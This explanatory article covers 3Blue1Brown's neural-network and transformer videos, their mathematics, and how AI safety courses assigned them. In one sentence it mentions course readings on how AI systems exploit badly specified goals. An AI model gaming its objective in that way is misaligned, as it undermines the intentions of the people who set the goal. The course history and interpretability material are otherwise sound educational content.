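# 3Blue1Brown's neural network videos in AI safety courses and reading lists

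## What do the 3Blue1Brown neural network videos teach?

3Blue1Brown is a YouTube channel that explains mathematics through animation. Its series on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, began with four videos in 2017, and three more on large language models followed in 2024. AI safety is the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, and organisers of introductory courses on it assign these videos as preparation or background.

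Grant Sanderson created and runs the channel. He earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Stanford in 2015. According to KI-Campus' *Neural Networks*, he spent the following year making multivariable calculus lessons for Khan Academy before working on the channel full time.

The dates below come from 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, the lesson list on Sanderson's website. The running times come from other pages: Wellesley College's *Introduction to Neural Nets* for the 2017 chapters, clip.africa's *attention in transformers, visually explained* for chapters 5 and 6, Class Central's *How might LLMs store facts* for chapter 7, and Ludditus' *How does a LLM work* (2025) for the short overview.

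| YouTube chapter | Title | Date | Length | Number on the website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | But what is a neural network? | 5 October 2017 | 19:13 | 1 |
| 2 | Gradient descent, how neural networks learn | 16 October 2017 | 21:01 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | What is backpropagation really doing? | 3 November 2017 | 13:54 | 4 |
| 4 | Backpropagation calculus | 3 November 2017 | 10:18 | 5 |
| 5 | Transformers, the tech behind LLMs | 1 April 2024 | 27:14 | none |
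| 6 | Attention in transformers, step-by-step | 7 April 2024 | 26:10 | none |
| 7 | How might LLMs store facts | 31 August 2024 | 23 minutes | none |
| none | Large Language Models explained briefly | 20 November 2024 | 7:57 | none |

The 2017 chapters total about 64 minutes and the 2024 chapters about 76. Wellesley College has students stop before the end of the first three videos and makes the fourth optional, which leaves about 45 minutes of required viewing.

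The YouTube and website chapter numbers differ after chapter 2. The chapter 2 video includes a section called "Analyzing the network", which is listed in Class Central's outline for *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*. The website presents this material as a separate lesson 3, so the backpropagation lessons there are numbered 4 and 5. Someone who looks up "chapter 5" on the website may therefore find the calculus of backpropagation when they wanted transformers. Sanderson has also retitled some of the videos. Chapter 5 used to be called "But what is a GPT?", and reading lists use both the old and new titles. Chapter numbers from here on are the YouTube ones.

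### A network that reads digits

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, and its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Sanderson teaches all four 2017 chapters through one small example, a network that recognises handwritten digits. In 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, the written version of chapter 1, he asks the reader to think of a unit, or neuron, as just "a thing that holds a number".

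The input is an image of 28 × 28 pixels, so the first layer has 784 units, each holding the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Two "hidden" layers of 16 units follow. The last layer has 10 units, one per digit, and the unit with the highest value is the network's answer. Sanderson admits that the design of the hidden layers is arbitrary and that he chose 16 units because they fitted on the screen.

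Every unit after the first layer gets its number, its activation, from the layer before:

a = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

Each w is a weight, the strength of one connection. The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The b is a bias, which shifts the threshold at which the unit becomes active. With a bias of −10, the weighted sum has to exceed 10 before the unit's output rises above 0.5. To show what weights can do, Sanderson gives one unit positive weights on a short row of pixels and negative weights on the pixels just above and below. Its weighted sum is then largest for a thin bright line on a dark background, so the unit detects an edge in that one place.

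The network has 13,002 parameters. Of these, 12,960 are weights: 784 × 16 = 12,544 between the first two layers, 16 × 16 = 256 between the hidden layers, and 16 × 10 = 160 between the last hidden layer and the output. The other 42 are biases, one for each of the 16 + 16 + 10 units after the input layer.

Without a nonlinear function such as the sigmoid between layers, the whole network would reduce to a single linear function, and extra layers would add nothing. Sanderson mentions that practitioners now mostly use a simpler function, ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The sigmoid goes almost flat for large inputs, which slows training.

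### Loss, gradient descent and backpropagation

The 13,002 parameters start out random, and training changes them. Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss, or the "cost" in Sanderson's video *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*. The loss for one image is the sum of the squared differences between the network's outputs and the desired outputs. For example, if an image shows a 3 and the network outputs 0.4 for 3 instead of 1, 0.5 for 8 instead of 0, and 0 for every other digit, the loss is 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61. The loss for the whole network is the average over tens of thousands of labelled images. Once those images are fixed, it depends only on the parameters.

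Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient is the list of slopes, one per parameter, and each step moves every parameter slightly against its slope. For example, suppose there is a single parameter w and the loss is (w − 1)². At w = 3, the loss is 4 and the gradient is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. A step size of 0.1 moves w by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, down to 2.6, and the loss falls to 1.6² = 2.56. The gradient is now only 3.2, so the next step is shorter, and the steps keep shrinking as w approaches 1. If the step size (or learning rate) is too large, w can overshoot the minimum. With a step size of 1, w would jump from 3 to −1, where the loss is again 4, then back to 3, and would keep alternating between the two. Sanderson warns about this kind of overshooting, and also that the procedure finds only a local minimum, which depends on the starting point.

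The gradient for the digit network has 13,002 entries, which backpropagation computes. Sanderson explains the method twice. In chapter 3, which Sanderson and Pullen (2017) wrote up as *What is backpropagation really doing?*, he avoids notation and follows a single image of a 2. If the output unit for 2 has an activation of 0.2 and should be higher, a larger bias would raise it. So would larger weights, especially those attached to highly active units in the previous layer, because each weight multiplies the activation it is attached to. Different activations in the previous layer would also help. Training can't change these directly, but backpropagation works out which way each should move, adds up the desired changes across all ten output units, and uses the totals as the goal for the previous layer. Working backwards in this way produces a nudge for every weight and bias. The average of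 these nudges over all the images points in the direction of steepest descent. In practice, programmers average over random batches of perhaps 100 images, taking many rough steps instead of a few exact ones.

In chapter 4 Sanderson turns the same idea into calculus. Sanderson and Pullen's *Backpropagation calculus* (2017) starts from a network with one unit per layer. Write z for the weighted sum plus the bias, a for the resulting activation, and y for the output one wanted. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss C with respect to the last weight is a product of three factors:

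∂C/∂w = (previous activation) × σ′(z) × 2(a − y)

If the previous activation is 0.5 and z is 0, then a is 0.5 and the sigmoid's slope σ′(z) is 0.25. With y = 1, the product is 0.5 × 0.25 × 2 × (−0.5) = −0.125, which is negative, so a larger weight would lower the loss. If the previous activation had been 0, the product would be 0 and this image would give no reason to change the weight. Weights in earlier layers need a longer chain of factors, and where a unit feeds several units in the next layer, one adds up the contributions along each path. Not much else changes for a full-sized network. Wellesley's decision to make this chapter optional seems reasonable, since a viewer who stops after chapter 3 understands the mechanism and lacks only the means to calculate with it.

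### What the trained network does

In chapter 1, Sanderson justifies the layers by hoping that units in the first hidden layer will respond to little edges, that units in the second will respond to loops and long lines, and that the output layer will combine them. In 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, he checks whether the trained network works this way. It classifies about 96% of new images correctly, or about 98% after some adjustment of the hidden layers. But when he draws the weights leading into each unit of the first hidden layer as a 28 × 28 picture, the pictures look nearly random, with some loose blobs and no visible edges.

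He then feeds the network an image of random noise. The network classifies it as a 5, as confidently as it would a real 5, instead of giving ten low or similar outputs. Sanderson attributes much of this to the training set-up: every training image was a clean digit in the centre of the frame, and nothing in the loss rewarded an uncertain answer. The training procedure also makes no use of the fact that some pixels are neighbours.

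This is one tiny network, of a type that Sanderson dates to the 1980s and 1990s, so it is weak evidence of how larger or newer designs work inside. But it shows that a network can score well on unseen images while using a mechanism quite unlike the one its designer had in mind. This part comes late in a video about something else, but it may be the most useful few minutes of the 2017 chapters for someone heading into AI safety.

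### From text to vectors

The 2024 chapters are about large language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. These models use a design called the transformer. Sanderson takes his numbers from GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters.

*Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) explains that the first step is to cut the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A table called the embedding matrix holds a vector, or list, of 12,288 numbers for each token, for a total of 617,558,016 parameters. These numbers start out random and change during training, like the model's other parameters.

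Each vector is a point in a space with 12,288 dimensions. After training, tokens with similar meanings tend to lie close together, and some directions seem to correspond to particular meanings. In the usual example, the step from "man" to "woman" is similar to the step from "king" to "queen". Sanderson tried this on a small word model and reports that "queen" was somewhat farther from the expected point than the example suggests, but that words for family relations worked better.

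The vectors then pass through two kinds of block, which alternate many times. Attention blocks move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptron blocks apply the same calculation to each vector separately. Sanderson leaves multilayer perceptrons to chapter 7, where he asks how they might store facts.

### How attention works

The word "mole" can mean an animal, a unit in chemistry or a mark on the skin, but the embedding matrix gives it the same vector every time, so the context has to be added later. In chapter 6, Sanderson shows how this could happen with the sentence "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest", in which the adjectives should change the vector for "creature".

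Sanderson and Sun's *Attention in transformers, step-by-step* (2024) works through the calculation for one attention "head". Three matrices of parameters turn each token's vector into three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query represents what kind of tokens are relevant to this one (here, adjectives in front of a noun), and the key represents what kind of token this one is. A query and a key are compared by taking their dot product, which is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. A large dot product means that they point in a similar direction. In the example, the keys of "fluffy" and "blue" match the query of "creature", but the key of "the" does not.

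The head divides the scores by the square root of the number of entries in each key vector, which keeps the numbers stable, and then applies a function called softmax. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors, mostly those of "fluffy" and "blue", and adds it to the vector for "creature".

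Tokens cannot draw on later tokens. In training, the model predicts the next token at every position of a passage at once, and access to later tokens would reveal the answers. The program therefore sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights 0. Every pair of positions needs a score, so the grid of scores grows with the square of the text's length. At GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens, the grid has about 4.2 million entries per head.

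GPT-3 has 96 attention blocks, each with 96 such heads. Each head has about 6.3 million parameters, so attention accounts for just under 58 billion parameters, a third of the model.

Sanderson says more than once that he made up the adjective example, so it isn't evidence that GPT-3 has an adjective head. A real head has whatever weights lowered the loss during training, and what it does is much harder to work out.

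### Predicting the next word

After the last block, the model uses only the final vector in the sequence to continue the text, so that vector has to contain everything relevant from the passage. If the text is a mystery novel that breaks off at "Therefore the murderer was", the vector that began as plain "was" must encode the evidence. Another matrix converts it into 50,257 scores, one per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With only three candidates and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Before applying softmax, the program divides the scores by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 2, the same candidates get 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so unlikely tokens turn up more often. The program draws one token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

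The short overview, *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), covers the same material without the matrices. Sanderson made it for an exhibit at the Computer History Museum, according to the YouTube description reproduced in the blog post *A video*. Unlike chapters 5 and 6, it also sketches how a text predictor becomes an assistant. It describes a second stage of training, reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which workers flag unhelpful or problematic outputs and their corrections further change the parameters.

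The 2024 material otherwise covers training only briefly. At the end of chapter 7, *How might LLMs store facts*, Sanderson and Sun (2024) promised a further chapter on the loss that language models use, human feedback, and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training data. The loss, cross-entropy, has since become the subject of its own series. In 3Blue1Brown's *Reinventing Entropy*, Sanderson remarks that it takes one line of code, but that explaining why it is the right loss took him three videos. Sanderson's *But what is Cross-Entropy?* (2026) follows chapter 7 in the website's sequence. For a single prediction, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. In the example with three candidates, it would be 0.41 if the most likely token was the right one and 2.41 if the least likely was. The next lesson is a guest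 video on how AI generates images, so the sequence still has no chapter on human feedback and scaling laws.

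## How did the 2017 videos become assigned material in AI safety courses?

The clearest record of the 2017 videos' use in AI safety teaching comes from the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks. EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, first ran the course in 2021. The course's organisers later founded BlueDot Impact, which took it over. The videos began as an optional warm-up and became required viewing in later versions of the course. BlueDot later made them optional again in its courses for less technical people.

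### From a discussion group to week 0

In late 2020, people at the AI safety discussion group in Cambridge knew very different amounts about machine learning, and newcomers couldn't tell how much they needed to know. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, offered to write a structured curriculum. Ten leaders of AI safety groups tried it between January and March 2021.

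The earliest curriculum probably had no 3Blue1Brown videos, though the evidence is indirect. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, which someone adapted from EA Cambridge's syllabus, opens with a week on AGI and superintelligence and has no week on machine learning and none of the videos. It also requires the essay "Will humans build goal-directed agents?", which Ngo had made optional by late 2021, so the adapter seems to have worked from an earlier version. But the adapter could have cut an introductory week.

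The second round, in summer 2021, opened with a live talk in which Ngo introduced machine learning to participants who knew little about it. The organisers gave two counts for this round, about 150 participants and 25 facilitators in one and 168 participants and 28 facilitators in the other.

The videos appear in the curriculum that Ngo published late that year for the next round, due to run from January to March 2022. The curriculum began with an optional "week 0" on machine learning, which had a lecture and group exercises instead of the usual discussion. Participants first read Ngo's own *A short introduction to machine learning*, which presents neural networks and optimisation as the two key components of deep learning, the approach behind most modern AI. They then watched chapter 1 on neural networks and chapter 2 on optimisation for "more details and intuitions". The last item was part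 of a lecture on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. People who didn't know basic statistics had two extra readings on linear regression.

Both videos were core resources, so Ngo expected anyone who took week 0 to watch them. But someone who already knew machine learning could skip the week and finish the course without seeing either.

### The videos' share of core time

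Chapters 1 and 2 together take about 40 minutes. The table compares this with the total core time of the unit they belonged to, using the course designers' estimates.

| Course and version | Place in the course | Core time | Share for chapters 1 and 2 | Chapter 3 | Ngo's introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, late 2021 | optional week 0 | 100 min | 40% | not core | core |
| Alignment, 2022 | optional week 0 | 130 min | 31% | further reading | core |
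| Alignment, 2023 | introductory week, which people with experience could skip | 45 min | 89% | not listed | optional |
| Governance, summer 2023 | week 1 | 100 min | 40% | not core | core |
| Alignment, from June 2024 | unit 1 | 120 min | 33% | not listed | optional |
| Governance, from late 2024 | unit 1 | 130 min | none (both optional) | not listed | optional |

The 2021 figure leaves out the statistics readings. With those 20 minutes included, the share is a third.

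For the 2022 version, Ngo dropped the statistics readings and expected participants to have "some fluency in basic statistics and mathematical notation". He still required no background in machine learning. He added a ten-minute demonstration of Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, and extended the reinforcement learning lecture from 40 minutes to an hour. Chapter 3 came first among the further readings. In one exercise, participants had to compare fitting a linear regression with training a neural network on the same data. In another, they had to say what would happen to a deep network if they removed all its nonlinear functions, such as the sigmoid.

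The next round ran from February to April 2023. In BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment*, the organisers described themselves as the same team under a new name. The core list in BlueDot Impact's *Introduction to Machine Learning*, the introductory week of the 2023 alignment course, consists of the two videos and a short one on self-supervised learning, the kind of training used for language models. The share was 89% because BlueDot had cut almost everything else, including Ngo's introduction, which became optional, and not because participants watched more of Sanderson. The videos, which in 2021 had filled in the details of Ngo's framework, were now the main introduction.

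This week may have had a longer reading list earlier in 2023. BlueDot warned beginners that the core readings would take roughly 45 minutes longer than in other weeks, which can't be right for a list that takes 45 minutes in total, so the warning looks like a leftover. *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), another group's syllabus, may preserve the longer list. It shares a sentence almost word for word with BlueDot's page, and its core readings for week 0 total 155 minutes and include chapter 3. If that list does come from BlueDot, then chapter 3 was briefly core before BlueDot dropped it. The other group could also have moved the video into the core readings on its own.

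The 45-minute list doesn't include chapter 3, even as optional material, although BlueDot wanted participants to be able to explain backpropagation by the end of the week. Chapter 4 isn't on any of these lists.

### Into the main course

In March 2024 the alignment course still had a week 0. It had no discussion session of its own, and participants had to fit it into the same week as their icebreaker session. Adam Jones (2024), who worked on the curriculum at BlueDot, reports in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that several people mixed up the two. He also notes that people arrived at the accompanying launch event with very different levels of preparation.

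BlueDot removed week 0 for the next round. BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) explains that the team moved the key content into week 1 and turned some core readings into further resources after realising that they "were not strictly necessary to understand the rest of the course". The team kept Chapters 1 and 2 as core readings, but not the video on self-supervised learning.

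This helps to date BlueDot Impact's *AI and the years ahead*, an undated list for unit 1 that includes both videos among its six core resources. The list must come from the June 2024 course, which ran until October (Jones, 2024, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*), or from a later one, because in the March course the introduction to machine learning was still a separate week. The unit's title isn't enough to date the list, since BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) already uses it for the first session of the March course.

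The videos' share fell to a third because the unit now also covered the effects of AI and why people build it. But they were more firmly part of the alignment course than ever, because BlueDot had made them core resources in a regular week with its own discussion session and no longer set them apart for people who lacked the background.

### The governance course

AI governance concerns the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI, and many who study it have no technical training. In summer 2021, EA Cambridge offered governance groups a short substitute for the last three weeks of Ngo's curriculum. BlueDot Impact designed a new governance course in 2023.

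That course made both videos core. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, Reynolds's record of the core content, lists them in week 1 with Ngo's introduction, an explanation of how ChatGPT works, and a paper by Ben Buchanan on the "AI triad" of algorithms, data and computing power. BlueDot Impact's *Introduction to Machine Learning* for the governance course, which has the same title as the alignment unit, has a different, two-hour core list. This version keeps both videos but makes Ngo's introduction optional and articles on trends in computing power and on the chip maker Nvidia core, so BlueDot probably revised the unit between rounds.

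In 2023, the governance course for people going into policy put the videos in its first regular week, while the more technical course still had them in a week that some participants could skip. This makes sense if BlueDot saw the videos as a way to fill gaps in background knowledge, since more of the governance participants would have had such gaps.

BlueDot changed its approach around the end of 2024. BlueDot Impact's *How AI Systems Work*, the opening unit of a later governance course, lists chapters 1 and 2 as optional, along with chapter 5 under its old title. Its core list instead has Sanderson's eight-minute overview of large language models and an article by Jones. Both came out in late November 2024, so this version of the unit can't be older than that. BlueDot Impact's *How AI systems work*, the corresponding unit of its Intro to Transformative AI course, also lists the overview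 and the article as core and chapters 1 and 2 as optional.

*How Does AI Learn?* (Jones, 2024) starts with an estate agent who has data on past sales and wants to price houses. The agent draws a line of best fit, y = ax + b, through the data. The numbers a and b are the parameters, and the agent can find them by starting with random values and improving them through trial and error. The example introduces learning from data with only two parameters, far fewer than Sanderson's digit network has.

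BlueDot doesn't seem to have explained the change. One likely reason is that the overview deals directly with chatbots, the systems governance participants most often have to think about, whereas the 2017 chapters devote 40 minutes to handwritten digits. The new unit was no shorter than the old one, so BlueDot can't have made the change only to save time.

A video probably loses most of its viewers when it moves to the optional list. Jones found that in the March 2024 alignment course, a further resource rarely had more than 20 readers. He excluded resources that had previously been core, so the figure may be too low for the 2017 chapters. Some participants may also have read resources without marking them as done. Even so, he concluded that BlueDot should put most of its effort into the core resources.

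### What BlueDot asks of applicants in 2026

In February 2026, BlueDot Impact (2026) listed four current courses: AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, AI Governance and Biosecurity. The *AGI Strategy* outline has five units, on the race to AGI, the drivers of AI progress, possible harms, strategies and ways to contribute. None of the units is an introduction to machine learning.

Technical AI Safety covers much of what the alignment course used to cover, and it assumes some background. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, applicants should understand the basics of how developers train large language models and fine-tune them, which means training them further for a particular purpose. Applicants should also know that data, algorithms and computing power drive AI development, and that "the reward function for neural networks is optimized through gradient descent". The quoted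 wording is loose, because gradient descent lowers a loss and "reward" is a term from reinforcement learning.

For people who lack this background, BlueDot Impact recommends AI Foundations, a two-hour, self-paced course. It in effect replaces the old week 0 with a separate course that people take beforehand. BlueDot designed it for people who have no technical background beyond high-school mathematics but need to understand AI well enough to judge how robust a safety technique is. It has a single unit, "How does AI learn", and bonus exercises on the mathematics of reinforcement learning, gradient descent and backpropagation.

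The public description of AI Foundations doesn't list the unit's resources, so it is unclear whether the course uses any 3Blue1Brown videos. The unit has almost the same title as Jones's article, which suggests that it includes the article. It could also include chapters 1 and 2, since two hours would leave room for them.

The resource list for *The technical challenge with AI*, the first unit of BlueDot Impact's Technical AI Safety course, does not include the videos. Participants begin with readings on what alignment is and how AI systems exploit badly specified goals. The course resembles the early reading list from Cambridge in this respect, but BlueDot now tells applicants what they should know before they start.

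### Why these videos?

Ngo and BlueDot explained only briefly why they chose the videos. Ngo wanted to add detail and intuition to his written introduction. In 2023, BlueDot told participants to use chapter 1 to understand "the basic neural network architecture" and chapter 2 to understand how gradient descent works. Neither compared the videos with other introductions, so any further explanation of their choice is inference.

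The videos were probably assigned largely because they fit the plan of week 0. Ngo had divided deep learning into neural networks and optimisation, and Sanderson had a 20-minute video on each. Their length also mattered, because participants had about two hours to prepare for each week. Ngo's 2022 list also includes a lecture by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that builds up neural networks and backpropagation from the basics. Ngo described it as very comprehensive, but it takes 150 minutes, and he put it under further readings. The limited preparation time would also explain why he stopped after chapter 2. Chapter 3 would have added 15 minutes to a week that already took beginners about half an hour longer than most.

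The series was also a common choice outside AI safety. Wellesley College assigns it in computer science, and WestGrid, a research computing organisation in western Canada, had learners watch all four chapters before a session on PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. WestGrid's *What are neural networks?* recommends the videos as "easy to watch, fun" and as an excellent introduction to how a simple network works. These examples don't prove what Ngo had in mind, but they make his choice look ordinary, since he needed a short introduction to neural networks and teachers with no connection to AI safety picked the same one.

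Some teachers of beginners are more cautious. In *Introducing beginners to the mechanics of machine learning*, Posner plays only a few minutes of chapter 1 in a lecture, "until he threatens to get into the math". By contrast, BlueDot assigned two whole videos to governance participants in 2023, though it later made them optional.

Participants' ratings may help explain why BlueDot kept the videos as long as it did. Jones found that core videos in the March 2024 alignment course averaged 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for core resources overall. One participant who already knew quite a bit about neural networks called a video "a helpful refresher", which sounds like a comment on one of Sanderson's. But Jones gave no separate figure for the 3Blue1Brown videos, and the gap is small in a course where 91% of core resources averaged above 4. The ratings also came more than two years after Ngo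 chose the videos, so they can't explain his choice.

Habit probably played a part as well. People who revise a curriculum usually start from the last version, and the organisers have encouraged other groups to run their own versions of the course since 2021. Ngo's choice for one optional week could therefore spread without anyone reconsidering the alternatives. The *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* still had an optional week 0, with Ngo's introduction followed by chapters 1 and 2, months after BlueDot had dropped that format.

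## Where are the 2024 videos assigned, and what do interpretability guides recommend?

BlueDot has made little use of the 2024 chapters beyond listing chapter 5 as optional. Some student groups run their own introductory courses that still have an optional week 0, and two of them recommend chapters 5 and 6 for that week.

### University courses

The student group MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) relies on the series most heavily. Its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is the summer curriculum for an eight-week reading group whose members do all their work in the weekly meetings, except for Week 0, which they complete alone and only if they need it. MAIA wants participants to be able to explain roughly how neural networks are trained and describe the basic architecture of a transformer.

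The main resource for the week is chapters 1 to 6. The organisers estimate that these take about two hours, and the running times add up to 1 hour 58 minutes. They call a solid understanding of the videos "fully sufficient" for both objectives. Everything else on the list, including the Karpathy lecture from Ngo's further readings, is for people who want more depth.

MIT assigns more of the series than any of the BlueDot courses did, and its list leaves out Ngo's written introduction. But the organisers' objectives are modest. They want conceptual understanding rather than practical skill, and they expect most participants to skip the week. Chapters 1 to 3 explain training well enough for the first objective, chapters 5 and 6 cover most of the second, and chapter 4 isn't needed for either.

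The Brown AI Safety Team recommended the same six chapters in fall 2024, for an eight-week programme for people considering a career in technical AI safety research. The videos were one of six resources in an optional session 0, alongside Ngo's introduction, a lecture on reinforcement learning and a separate explanation of transformers. The organisers wrote beside the link to the series that "all except Chapter 7 are useful". Sanderson had published chapter 7 on 31 August, two weeks before the programme's application deadline, so the organisers probably judged it soon after it came out.

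The *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum*, which doesn't name the group behind it, includes none of the 2024 chapters. Its week 0 covers three techniques (neural networks, gradient descent and backpropagation) and three kinds of learning task. Chapters 1 to 3 each cover one of the techniques. Transformers aren't among the week's topics, and the only resource on them is listed as further reading. The group probably hadn't revisited week 0, since nothing in it is newer than 2022, while later weeks include papers from 2024.

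### How a multilayer perceptron could store a fact

Chapter 7, which MIT and Brown both leave out, is about the multilayer perceptron blocks that alternate with attention blocks in a transformer. If a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", its parameters must somehow store the connection between Jordan and basketball. Sanderson and Sun show how one block could do this.

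The example assumes that one direction in the model's vector space stands for the first name Michael, another for the last name Jordan and a third for basketball, and that all three are nearly perpendicular. It also assumes that a vector's dot product with one of these directions is 1 if the vector encodes that idea, and 0 or negative if it doesn't. Since the full name takes up two tokens, an earlier attention block must already have added "Michael" to the vector for "Jordan".

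The block first multiplies this vector by a large matrix, which amounts to taking the vector's dot product with each row. Suppose one row is the sum of the Michael and Jordan directions. The dot product with that row is then 2 for the full name and at most 1 for anything else. The block then adds a bias, here −1, and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0.

| Name in the text | Dot product with the row | After adding the bias | After ReLU |
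|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alexis Jordan | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| neither name | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The last column shows the activation of one neuron, which is active only when both names are present. Without the bias and ReLU, the neuron would also respond to Michael Phelps, half as strongly as to Michael Jordan.

A second matrix then turns the neurons' activations back into a vector of the original size. Each neuron has its own column in this matrix. The block multiplies each column by its neuron's activation, adds up the results, and adds that sum to the vector that came in. If the column for the Michael Jordan neuron is the basketball direction, the block adds basketball to the vector when that neuron is active. The same column could also include the directions for the Chicago Bulls and the number 23.

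In GPT-3, the first matrix in each block has 49,152 rows, four times the 12,288 entries of each vector. Each matrix has about 604 million parameters, so the two matrices in a block have about 1.2 billion. The 96 blocks together have about 116 billion, or two-thirds of the model's parameters, so someone who stops after chapter 6 has not seen what most of the parameters do. The design should still look familiar from the digit network in chapter 1.

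Sanderson borrowed the example from interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. They concluded that early multilayer perceptron layers combine the parts of a name into a vector from which later layers can read the sport, much like Sanderson's two-name test. However, the computation was spread over several layers, and the researchers could not trace it to particular neurons. By their own account, they fell short of their goal of explaining the mechanism fully.

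The single Michael Jordan neuron is a teaching device, as Sanderson acknowledges near the end of the chapter when he says that individual neurons very rarely stand for one clean idea.

### Superposition

The likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as a name or a sport. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions that are all perpendicular to one another, so GPT-3's vectors could hold at most 12,288 features if the network used only perpendicular directions. But if the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees, say between 85 and 95, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The features then interfere somewhat, because a vector that contains one feature also appears to contain a little of many others.

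Sanderson's demonstration of this in the video was wrong. He took 10,000 random vectors with 100 dimensions and had a program push them apart until every angle between them seemed to lie between 89 and 91 degrees. In the written version, he explains that a few pairs had ended up almost parallel, out of sight at the edges of the plot, and that he doubts the result is possible. The Welch bound, a standard result, rules it out, because any 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions must include a pair at least 5.7 degrees away from perpendicular.

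The general point still holds at the scale of real models. A viewer, Nick Yoder, calculated that a space with 12,288 dimensions can hold more than 40 billion directions if the angles between them can be as small as 85 degrees. With a limit of 89 degrees, the effect only becomes interesting above 250,000 dimensions. The extra room therefore depends heavily on how much interference a model can tolerate.

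These figures show that the room exists, but not that networks use it. Anthropic's researchers tested whether they do in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), using networks small enough to understand completely. They trained the networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then restore the original list. One experiment had 20 features and only five numbers. When every feature was present all the time, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network began to store more than five, at first by pairing features in exactly opposite directions.

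A network can benefit from storing two features in a single number h when both features are rare. Feature A adds its value to h, feature B subtracts its value, and the network outputs ReLU(h) for A and ReLU(−h) for B. If A is 0.8 and B is 0, then h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, both correct. If A is 0.8 and B is 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, both wrong. If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the other, both are present only 1% of the time, and the network does better by storing both than by dropping one. This requires the ReLU. Without it, the networks in the experiment always kept just the five most important features.

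The paper proves that superposition happens in some neural networks, but Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how far their findings carry over to real networks. Chapter 7 also presents superposition only as a possible explanation for why language models are hard to interpret and why they improve so much with size. Sanderson suggests that viewers who want to go further look up sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to try to separate the overlapping features.

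### Why leave out chapter 7?

Neither MIT nor Brown gives a reason. Chapter 7 would have added 23 minutes to MIT's two hours, and participants can describe the basic architecture of a transformer without it, as long as they know that the multilayer perceptron blocks exist. MIT's list may also predate the chapter. The series had exactly six chapters between April and August 2024, and a list from those months could have been reused the following year. That can't explain Brown's decision, because its organisers mentioned chapter 7 by number. Length is not a convincing explanation for Brown either, since the organisers included a much longer lecture on reinforcement learning. They may have found the chapter too speculative or too specialised for an introduction to machine learning.

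Courses that go on to cover interpretability lose useful preparation by omitting Chapter 7. MAIA's curriculum, for example, has a later week that includes linear probes, which researchers use to test whether a direction in a model's vectors corresponds to a given property. Chapter 7 prepares viewers for this because much of it shows how to take the dot product of a vector and a direction and interpret the result.

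The Spring 2025 syllabus would have gained even more from chapters 5 to 7. Its week 4 core readings include the first three sections of *Toy Models of Superposition* and a paper on sparse autoencoders in language models. Participants who relied on week 0 would reach these papers without any required introduction to transformers. Chapters 5 to 7 provide one in 76 minutes and end with superposition.

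### What interpretability guides recommend

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out what computations a trained network performs. Guides for people who want to do this research often recommend 3Blue1Brown, but usually for linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. That material is in *Essence of Linear Algebra*, a separate series from the neural network videos.

Neel Nanda, the first author of the DeepMind study behind chapter 7, wrote *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites* with Smith. The guide suggests either 3Blue1Brown or the textbook *Linear Algebra Done Right* for linear algebra. It recommends Karpathy's lecture for neural networks. For transformers, it recommends Nanda's own videos, in which he explains the design and then programs GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch.

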